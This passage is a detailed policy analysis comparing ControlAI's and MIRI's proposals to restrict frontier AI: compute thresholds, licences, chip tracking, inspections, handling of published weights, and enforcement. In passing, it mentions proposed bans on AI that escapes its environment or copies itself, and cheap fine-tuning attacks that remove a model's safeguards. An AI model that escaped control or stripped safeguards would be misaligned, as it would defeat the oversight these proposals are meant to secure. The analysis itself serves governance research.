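To meet the fourth condition, the plan requires strict licences for models above a certain size, judged largely by training compute. In a letter to the White House five months later, ControlAI set the threshold for a training licence at 10²⁵ FLOP.

A Narrow Path starts with controls on the companies that own the chips. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report to the authorities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They would also need mechanisms for shutting a model down. Controls built into the chips could later handle some of these tasks. If a developer without its own data centre tried to rent a large cluster, the regulator would therefore find out, even if the developer never applied for a licence.

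The national regulator would monitor the ban on AI improving AI, grant licences and check safety justifications. Its powers against a developer that breaks the rules go well beyond fines. It could:

- stop a training run or close a whole project;
- revoke a licence permanently;
- have a company dismiss the team responsible;
- prosecute individuals;
- in extreme cases, dissolve the company and auction its assets.

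The threat to individuals is probably the more useful deterrent. A company racing for a very large prize might treat a fine as a cost of business, but an engineer who could go to prison has a personal reason to refuse an order or report it.

In an emergency, the regulator could call on the cloud provider or the developer to shut down a model. One reader worried that these companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money and customers. The reader proposed giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it was used needlessly, but then concluded that controls in the chips might be meant to give the regulator this power eventually, with the provider's switch as a stopgap. At least until then, the speed of an emergency response would depend on a company with a financial reason to delay.

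ControlAI has since developed these ideas in briefs for particular governments. In one, it proposes turning national AI safety institutes into the independent regulators it calls for. In another, it describes an application licence with automatic approval for models that differ little from ones already licensed.

### What happens to published weights

The 2023 treaty expressly covers the release of model weights. It bans the transfer and possession of models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could publish weights if national safeguards allowed it, but each later user would also have to show compliance.

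The controls in Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* apply to published weights by implication, and some would restrict them more effectively than others. The training licence is the most effective, because it applies before there are any weights to copy. If publishing weights counts as deployment, as it surely should, the safety justification would also require the developer to show that the model stays within its limits after strangers have retrained it. No current method, including the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, can establish this for a capable general-purpose model. A regulator that took the requirement seriously would therefore refuse publication of nearly any model that was dangerous without its safeguards.

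The emergency powers would do little after a model's weights are released. A cloud provider can shut down the copies on its own machines, and chips with built-in controls might one day block a listed model from running, but other copies would stay in use. The ban on models that can break out of their environment also loses much of its purpose once the weights are public, because the model is already outside that environment.

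The larger gap in A Narrow Path concerns models below the licensing threshold. Their developers don't need a training licence, and if they publish the weights, other people can continue the training.

### One company's attempt

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, sell access to it for a few months and then publish the weights. The formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's training compute. Training would take about 57 days on ten thousand H100s.

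Under the 2023 treaty, no regulator could approve the run, because it is 24 times over the Moratorium Threshold. *A Narrow Path* would let the company apply for a training licence, assuming the trigger is the 10²⁵ FLOP in ControlAI's 2025 letter. The company would first rent the chips from a provider that checks its identity and reports the order. It would then apply to the regulator and explain how the model will stay below superhuman general ability.

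If the regulator agrees, the engineers might then want an older chatbot to write practice problems and mark the new model's answers during post-training. On a strict reading, this would break the first condition, because the chatbot is a found system and using it improves the new model. A marking program that the engineers wrote by hand would be allowed. If they used the chatbot anyway, the regulator could stop the run.

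After training a model, the company has to justify the model's safety before selling access. It can cite filters, user accounts and the provider's ability to switch the model off. It can't use those arguments to justify publishing the weights, because the justification must hold for every modified copy. It probably won't get permission to publish, though it could keep selling access.

The company might instead cut the training data to 16 trillion tokens. The run then takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no longer needs a training licence under the 2025 figure. The resulting model may still be very good, as DeepSeek-V3.2 is with even less compute. If the company publishes the weights, a second company could train them on another 16 trillion tokens. Each run would be below the licensing threshold, although the final model would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A regulator would have to count all the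 compute used to train a set of weights, whoever did the training, to catch this.

### Would the regulators be independent?

In June 2025, ControlAI and the research organisation Apart Research held a policy sprint in which outsiders looked for flaws in the plan. Phase 0 calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", and one participant argued that China's political system cannot provide them. A Chinese regulator answers to the Party and the central government, and faces pressure from local governments and companies. It might approve a report that understates a training run, then accept a doctored test, until a company was close to superintelligence and the regulator was either unaware or complicit.

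The critique supports this with cases from other industries. China's attempts to set up an independent electricity regulator in the early 2000s ran into such pressures, as did financial oversight around Ant Group's share offering in 2020. In AI, the two main enforcement bodies act in campaigns that follow state or Party priorities, and enforce the rules selectively between campaigns. These cases are analogies, and none involves a treaty obligation or a danger that the Party might consider existential. Still, they make it unwise to assume that an agency would be independent because a treaty requires it.

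The proposed remedy is to ask for competence and verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear regulators sit within Party-led ministries, yet International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work alongside them, and by most accounts the system functions well. This model suits some parts of *A Narrow Path* better than others. Foreign inspectors could count chips and check how much compute a training run used. They would find it much harder to prove that a regulator had given in to pressure when assessing a safety justification, because whether one is good enough is a matter of judgement.

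Local officials are a second weak point, because they gain growth and prestige when an AI company does well in their region. During China's clean-air programme of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The critique recommends central supervision of AI as well, and perhaps a role for the Party committees inside technology companies. It presents this tentatively, since more Party control fits badly with an independent regulator and would leave nobody to check the central authorities.

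Companies might also evade the thresholds. In the critique's scenario, a developer trains several models below the licensing threshold, passes a basic audit and then merges the models into a much more capable system. It is uncertain how much capability merging would add, and continuing to train one set of weights in several declared runs, as in the example above, looks easier. The critique also points out that some models improve a great deal when they use more computing to answer each question, which a limit on training computing doesn't count.

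The most serious objection is that governments could change their minds. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips at scale, which gives it a reason to stay in a treaty that preserves its access to foreign markets. As its own industry improves, it would lose less by leaving. According to the critique, the United States is already in that position, and American companies and politics may currently be the greater obstacle to an agreement. *A Narrow Path* deals with defection in Phase 1, when the Phase 0 treaty should already be in force. A reviewer of a separate entry, Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), likewise noted that Phase 0 gives countries few incentives to join. By its own account, that entry's recommendations would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

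ControlAI helped run the exercise and still asks for independent regulators in its later brief for national governments, so the objection applies to the brief too. According to the China critique, modest revisions could fix some of the problems. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules could face sanctions, while members could get advanced chips with built-in controls, senior posts in GUARD, the best safety-tested models and a share of the profits from any safe AGI. The offer of chips would attract a country only until it could make its own, which China might well manage within the 20 years.

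## ControlAI's proposals to national governments, 2025–2026

*A Narrow Path* requires a treaty, which no parliament can bring about by itself. In early 2025 ControlAI began asking legislators for the measures in it that one government could enact alone. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes the campaign. Supporters first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then brief everyone involved in democratic decisions, including civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. Anyone can do this in their own country without joining ControlAI.

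### A regulator that one country can set up

ControlAI's short brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out the policies. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, governments agreed to build up their AI safety institutes, which test models but mostly rely on developers to cooperate. ControlAI would turn these institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, data centres and cloud providers would need one to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and companies would need one to build applications on a licensed model.

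The limit for data centres is low. About 200 H100s would reach it at the chip speed implied by the European Commission's example, and they would cost roughly $6 million at MIRI's 2025 price. A cluster at the limit would take 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to finish a run large enough to need a training licence. The regulator would therefore know about many operators long before they could train a frontier model. Licensed operators would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities.

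ControlAI also wants the rules to depend on benchmarks of general intelligence, but doesn't specify scores. An AI Safety Board would set them and could order a model's shutdown. The wording is unclear about whether the rules apply when a developer exceeds either the compute threshold or the benchmark, or only when it exceeds both. If one is enough, the rules could cover capable models below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3.2. If both are required, the benchmark would only reduce the number of models covered.

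Some capabilities would be illegal in models of any size. These bans repeat the four safety conditions of 2024 and add that the regulator could forbid a model to access outside networks even with its owner's authorisation. That could affect ordinary AI agents, which browse websites and operate software for their users. The brief also mentions unauthorised replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines, but does not list it as a separate ban. The rule against escaping presumably covers it. A developer that broke a ban could lose its licences, be forced to delete its systems and be prosecuted.

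### The letter to the White House

ControlAI sent its comments on the planned US AI Action Plan on 14 March 2025. The comments propose the same licences and bans as the brief but adapt the institutions to the United States. ControlAI proposed moving the US AI Safety Institute out of the Department of Commerce and making it an agency run by commissioners from both parties, like the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from AI companies could pay for it. ControlAI also suggested a "deal" in which other countries, including China, would accept American safety standards and pay a share of the cost, rather than a treaty between equals.

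The letter contains nothing about open weights, and nothing about exporting models or chips. Its one mention of proliferation concerns nuclear weapons.

The licences would still make it hard to publish the largest models. An applicant for a training licence would need a procedure for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous, and no such procedure works on downloaded copies. The application licence would also cover modifications, so anyone who fine-tuned a licensed open model into a product would have to apply. In practice, only people who obey the law would do so. Developers could publish smaller models, such as gpt-oss-120b, without a licence unless the models had a banned capability.

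By contrast, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### Recruiting legislators

ControlAI started with British lawmakers in late 2024, mostly by writing to people it had never met. By its own count, more than 20 lawmakers publicly supported its campaign within three months, over a third of those it had briefed. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, citing The Guardian, reported more than 100 supporters in December 2025. An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, reported 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 at the end of July.

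These figures show concern about superintelligence but not support for banning it. The lawmakers signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls superintelligent AI a threat to national and global security and asks Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It mentions neither a ban nor a licence. Since the government had already promised this regulation, a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy.

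In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government did not consider a ban the right approach.

The forum assessment rates the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. About three staff members held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed ControlAI's statement after meeting them. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that asks lawmakers to support a specific bill. This comparison is too favourable to ControlAI, whose statement names no legislation. The assessment still classes signing it as a high commitment, a level it illustrates with publicly backing specific legislation. Its authors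 disclose as a conflict of interest that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

ControlAI's limited access to ministers helps to explain why it concentrated on backbenchers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, official records show at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

ControlAI has since expanded abroad, and by June 2026 it had briefed more than 300 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. In the United States, ControlAI counts over 100 briefings since mid-2025, but these include briefings of congressional staff. According to the forum assessment, it had briefed 18 members of Congress in person.

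Some British supporters later acted in Parliament. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its help (Hansard, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment would also have put a definition of superintelligence into law, possibly for the first time anywhere. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. ControlAI also supported a kill-switch bill in the US Congress in July, as Rep. Lieu's office announced.

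### From licences to a ban

In December 2025 California Insider quoted Miotti as saying that "countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence". In February 2026 the Direct Institutional Plan still listed a licensing system alongside the ban. By May, ControlAI's draft law for Britain did not include licences.

That draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is the group's newest full policy text. Sobel introduced it in the Commons in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It differs from the earlier proposals in almost every part:

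| | 2024 plan | 2025 brief and letter | 2026 draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Ban on AI that is superhuman at general tasks | Ban on AI that surpasses humans at general tasks | Ban on AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the state |
| AI that improves AI | Ban | Ban | Ban if the AI directs the work without human approval at each stage |
| Large training runs | Licence | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP | No licence or FLOP limit, but compulsory precautions |
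| Proof of safety before use | Required | Required | Not required |
| Chips and cloud computing | Customer checks and reports | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Customer registers and reports from providers the minister selects |
| Enforcement | Independent regulator | Independent regulator | Home Secretary, who may delegate |

The new definition concerns power instead of intelligence. An AI system that did most office work better than people would have broken the 2025 rule. Under the draft bill it would count as superintelligence only if it could also defeat or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police, and seriously damage national security as a result.

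The rule on AI that improves AI is also narrower. The 2024 plan seemed to forbid engineers from letting an older chatbot write practice problems for a new model. The new rule would allow this if a person approved the methods before each important stage, but it would not let engineers hand the chatbot the whole project.

The bill doesn't require a licence, so a company could start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP without asking anyone. But ministers must restrict four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, each without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve any of these skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. An improvement is material if an expert would call it meaningful. A British developer that deliberately produced a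 jump in autonomous hacking like the one AISI measured in Mythos Preview would probably be committing a crime, and no regulator could authorise the work.

The draft would therefore restrict more than the public message suggests, which is a ban on superintelligence that leaves other AI alone. A company working on an ordinary frontier model would have to filter its training data, avoid rewarding the four skills, and watch for other abilities that might indirectly improve those skills. It would need legal advice well before its models approached superintelligence.

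The bill's omission of an independent regulator is more surprising, because other British politicians have taken up the idea. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* called for legal powers to stop dangerous AI development. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause training and block deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee's proposal is closer to ControlAI's 2025 brief than ControlAI's own bill is.

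### What remains of the limits on proliferation

The 2026 draft bill has nothing like the 2023 draft treaty's ban on transferring and possessing large models, and no clause on publishing weights. Four of its provisions could still affect open models:

- Designated chip and cloud providers must record who uses their computing capacity, how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose.
- Developers must filter training data to keep out material that builds the precursor skills. This may work poorly for hacking, the first skill on the list.
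- If a precursor skill in a model approaches a dangerous level, the Home Secretary can give the developer an emergency direction for up to six months, and renew it. This could presumably include an order not to publish.
- After a conviction for developing superintelligence, the court must order the forfeiture and destruction of the weights, along with any copies and derivatives.

The order to destroy copies comes after a trial, too late to recall a published model. The bill also exempts activities carried out wholly abroad. The emergency direction is more useful, provided that somebody notices the danger before the developer publishes. Developers don't have to announce a release in advance or wait for a response, so the Home Secretary might not learn about a model until it is public. The Commons committee treats the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap in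 British law, which ControlAI's bill would leave largely open.

### Why ControlAI prefers a ban, and what critics say

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan calls itself "simple, obvious even, and that is the point", because the most direct way to get a law is to explain the danger to lawmakers. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the risk of extinction. For the same reason, ControlAI asks legislators to prohibit superintelligence and does not support moratoriums on data centres. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would be a threat to the country that built it, not a weapon it could use.

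None of these arguments explains why licences disappeared from the proposals. Two other reasons probably contributed. Licensing implies that some frontier models are safe enough to build, which is hard to reconcile with a message about extinction. It also burdens companies that aren't trying to build superintelligence, so it is harder to persuade a government that wants growth to adopt it.

Critics often say that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough to enforce a ban. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* argues that the American bill would require regulators to decide when improvements across a broad range of abilities become unacceptable. ControlAI's draft partly avoids the problem by defining superintelligence by the harm it could do. But a court would still have to predict whether a model could defeat the police or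 the army, which nobody can test. Enforcement would depend mostly on the precursor skills, which are easier to measure. For example, AISI already tests models for hacking.

Critics also warn that slowing American development would make the country less competitive. Miotti answers that ControlAI's draft bill for Congress, which the group has shared with offices in both parties, would let AI development for defence and business continue. The British draft is hard to reconcile with that promise, because its restrictions on hacking and weapons skills bind the Crown and so would presumably apply to the armed forces' own developers too.

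On China, Miotti now wants a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with others one by one, and back them with "credible deterrence" and Western control over advanced chips. This replaces the international institutions proposed in *A Narrow Path*. Miotti does not say what the deterrence would be, and the control over chips may not last. Hunt argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that countries racing to build superintelligent weapons could lose control of their own military systems, which none of them wants. That gives them a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on chips, but only if their governments believe the argument.

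The British government has moved partway towards ControlAI's position. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks. At the end of November, Burnham warned that AI systems able to build themselves without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point", much the same danger that ControlAI wants to address by banning automated AI research. He did not propose any bans, but according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants an international agreement under which people can step in when AI goes wrong and independent experts can check developers' work.

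## MIRI's draft international agreement to stop large training runs

ControlAI now asks individual countries to ban superintelligence at home and hopes that agreements between them will follow. MIRI's Technical Governance Team starts with an international agreement because it thinks a halt in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

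MIRI's draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for this ability, but they would not need to, because Article II treats any unauthorised training above the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. They would mostly count the arithmetic operations used in training.

The MIRI team would prefer to limit capabilities directly and treats limits on compute as an available substitute. It rejects licences for frontier models because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, so a licence wouldn't make a dangerous model safe.

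### Two governments with a veto

The countries that join would form a coalition with two main bodies. The Executive Council would set policy, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update definitions day to day. In an emergency, its Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

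The Council acts by consensus, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote unless the Council admits them. Scher and colleagues say the Council's membership reflects where the leading developers are, and that a small council can respond faster. Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

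The consensus rule weakens enforcement against the two countries where it matters most. A country that suspects another of hiding a data centre can request a challenge inspection, and the host must then open the site within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and access to all the technical body's information, and a veto would itself look suspicious. Smaller countries would have neither the veto nor a right to all the data.

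### What the draft allows and forbids

| Training run | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | 1 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens (9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP) |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval from American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens (7.2 × 10²³ FLOP) |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
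| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 (roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP) |

The middle band works much like a licensing system. Before a run starts, the technical body must receive a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. Its staff can examine the data only under supervision. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. This applies in other countries too, so a Brazilian university would need both approvals to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the table. The run may use only methods on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for intermediate copies of the model and pause the training if the model shows worrying abilities.

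Some safety research would fall into this band too. The *Deep Ignorance* models, for example, would have needed approval. Exemptions might help, since the technical body can authorise them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the Director-General considers safe, unless a Council member objects. An exemption can create a presumption of approval in the middle band, or allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft sets no upper limit for these exempt runs, so a very large medical model could go ahead if both governments were content.

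MIRI's draft counts operations more carefully than Miotti's 2023 treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations. It counts them either as the chips perform them or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower the count by using shorter numbers. It also counts reinforcement learning as training. That presumably includes the computing a model uses to generate its attempts, though a final text would need to specify this.

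The main limit is below the amount of compute developers were already using for training in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues don't claim to know at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they chose a limit low enough to leave some room for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships. The comparison is imperfect because MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use.

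### Sixteen chips

A cap on training works only if inspectors know where the large groups of chips are. The draft therefore requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips work together on one task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would exceed the threshold.

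The team checked the figure of sixteen by calculating how long such a cluster would take to reach the training thresholds. An H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The team assumes 8-bit training that uses half of each chip's capacity, which it calls realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so sixteen chips perform

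16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that speed,

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or 7.3 days.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years, a hundred times as long as a run of 10²² FLOP. The European Commission's example implies half this speed per chip, so the smaller run would take about two weeks and the larger one about four years. At either speed, somebody with sixteen undeclared chips could easily complete a run that should have been monitored, but would need years to break the main limit.

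The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is easier to break. By the same arithmetic, sixteen chips would reach it in 73 days. Anyone could legally own a cluster of that size without inspectors, and could then download an open model and post-train it past the limit.

People could also combine small clusters. Twenty clusters of sixteen H100s in different towns would cost about $10 million. If they could share the work efficiently over ordinary connections, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five weeks. The draft forbids this and restricts research on training across scattered machines, but enforcement would depend on someone detecting the violation.

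A lower limit would close some of these gaps but require many more inspections. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the present limit affects almost no private individuals. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find and that 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that an earlier version of the draft set the limit at eight chips. The November text mentions eight as a possible future limit.

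Owners would keep their chips, but those with smaller clusters might have to move them to shared facilities and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are and be inspected there. Each country would have to complete these arrangements within 120 days, update its register of chips at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

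An appendix to the draft has a slower timetable than the 120 days in Article V. Authorities would take charge of clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but finding the rest could take until the second year. In the meantime, a cluster of just under 100 H100s, which would cost about $3 million, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in four months, possibly long before anyone registered it.

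### Watching the chips work

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds a machine needed to make those processors. Scher speculates that about three factories produce nearly all of them, so inspectors could track each processor from the factory onward. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap annual production, to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

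Inspectors at the declared facilities would have to tell training from inference. The most promising method is to slow the links between groups of chips, because training needs much faster connections. In a typical large run, groups of perhaps 64 chips work on different parts of the data and exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step. Groups that only answer users' questions have little to exchange, so inference would continue almost normally, while a large training run would become very inefficient. This method would stop working if researchers learned to train well over slow links.

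Inspectors could also ask operators to declare what they had run on their chips, then rerun a small part of it elsewhere and compare the results. Ideally, the chips would report what they were running, but Scher thinks current chips aren't secure enough against a government that owns them and wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on people at the site, cameras and measurements of power use, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify.

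These measures are designed to detect training. Checking that an existing model isn't doing something dangerous during inference, such as research towards superintelligence, is much harder. In August 2025, the team thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. If models that can do such research arrive before the agreement, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, which would be more intrusive and might not be possible. This is one of the team's main reasons for wanting to stop large training runs soon.

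### Models that people have already downloaded

Article IV sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, which its notes explain is meant for models that exist before the agreement takes effect. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the team expected that developers would have openly released the weights of many of them. The team concludes that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", but that it is feasible to prevent large modifications through post-training. Any further training of an older model counts as post-training, so a developer can't avoid the limit by calling it a continuation of the first run.

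This rule is much milder than Miotti's proposed 2023 ban on possessing large models. People could keep their copies of the weights, download sites could keep hosting them, and companies could keep selling access to their existing closed models.

The limit would still prevent some big improvements, such as DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1, which took about six times the compute the draft allows. But people could still remove a model's safeguards. Each fine-tuning attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took less than 10²⁰ FLOP, under a hundredth of the amount at which monitoring begins. The draft therefore restricts how much more capable an old open model can become but does almost nothing about misuse of the abilities it already has.

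Even preventing large modifications may be harder than the team suggests, because some clusters are unmonitored and the limit applies to each run separately. Twenty groups could post-train the same open model in turn, each using slightly less than 10²² FLOP and publishing the result. None of them would have to report anything, yet the final version would have had almost twice the permitted amount of post-training. Counting all the training together would close this gap, and the same gap in ControlAI's plan, but inspectors would have to reconstruct an open model's training history, which nobody was required to record.

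Delay also increases the number of models that the main ban would not cover. Everyone could keep Kimi K2.5, for example, though training it took several times more compute than the limit allows.

### New open models

No article governs the publication of weights. A developer whose run had been approved could train the 8-billion-parameter model in the table and put it on a download site the same day. Below 10²² FLOP, it wouldn't have to tell anyone about the model at all. A few provisions come close to the subject:

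- Article VIII forbids countries to help with banned research or share it, including by publishing it. This could cover a new training method, but it would be a stretch to apply it to the weights of a model trained with approved methods.
- Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained under the agreement. Other governments can't get access to a model unless its owner agrees, but nothing stops an owner from giving it to everybody.
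- Article XV requires a country that withdraws to help make sure it can no longer train or deploy systems above the thresholds. It would have to surrender or disable its large clusters. The article doesn't restrict what members publish.
- Appendix B, a list of steps governments could take today, suggests that the United States and China develop standards for open weights in connection with biological and similar weapons. It also proposes that an American agency study what open-source models mean for national security.

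The inspectors who approve medium-sized runs can demand changes, which might include keeping the weights private, but the draft doesn't list this among the conditions. The tests in Article XIII are for deciding whether to revise the limits, not whether to allow a release.

The omission is understandable if no model trained below 10²⁴ FLOP can be dangerous. The team believes this only of models trained with 2025 algorithms, and it expects some algorithmic progress to continue despite the bans. If tests showed that approved models had become too capable, the technical body could lower the limit, but models already published would remain in use. Inspectors would already be on site for every run above 10²² FLOP, so requiring a test before publication would be a small addition to the draft.

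### Countries that refuse or cheat

The draft rewards countries for joining. Sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, while sales to other countries have a presumption of denial. Companies in those countries could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres.

Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. The attacking country must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing a government. Other members agree not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards,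 but it needs consensus to act, so it could hardly condemn an American or Chinese strike.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They claim only that states sometimes act this way. The threat is less credible between the two leading members, China and the United States, because unlike Iran, both have nuclear weapons, and a strike on either's data centres could start a far worse war. Each would hold back mostly because it knows that if it resumed the race, the other would too.

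A country can leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains open to attack if it tries to build superintelligence. The team admits that withdrawal is hard to prevent, and gives the example of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Stronger versions of the draft could let the United States and China install switches in each other's clusters, or make new chips stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their permission.

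### Earlier versions

Barnett and Scher's strategy paper of May 2025 proposed building an "Off Switch" first and halting later. The November draft sets out the limits and institutions for a halt and argues against waiting. In his talk, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. He argued for braking now because nobody can see the edge.

Between the two came *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same FLOP limits and the same sixteen-chip line, which is twice the number that the book itself calls clearly safe. The institutions are very different:

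| | Treaty draft issued with the book | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China at first |
| How it decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Approval of medium-sized runs | Automatic if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend the deadline | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
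| Carve-outs | Two-thirds of the council | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes |
| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Consensus of the Council |
| Information about declared runs | Confidential unless there is a violation | Available to the United States and China |

The November version seems more likely to attract the two countries it most needs, because neither would want a majority of fifteen to decide when foreigners could inspect its military sites. But it also gives every other country less influence and makes it easier for the two main powers to protect their own secret projects.

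The limits stayed the same in MIRI's May 2026 summary and in the conference version that Scher and colleagues released in July. The conference paper adds a reference to a public statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has public support and there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues present the agreement as one way to implement such a prohibition. The team estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a fixed limit has already become somewhat looser.

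### Getting from here to there

The treaty draft issued with the book comes with a warning against smaller first steps, because its writers fear that the situation won't become clearer until it is too late. The Technical Governance Team is more accommodating. Appendix C to the November draft describes six stages, as a possible path and not a recommendation:

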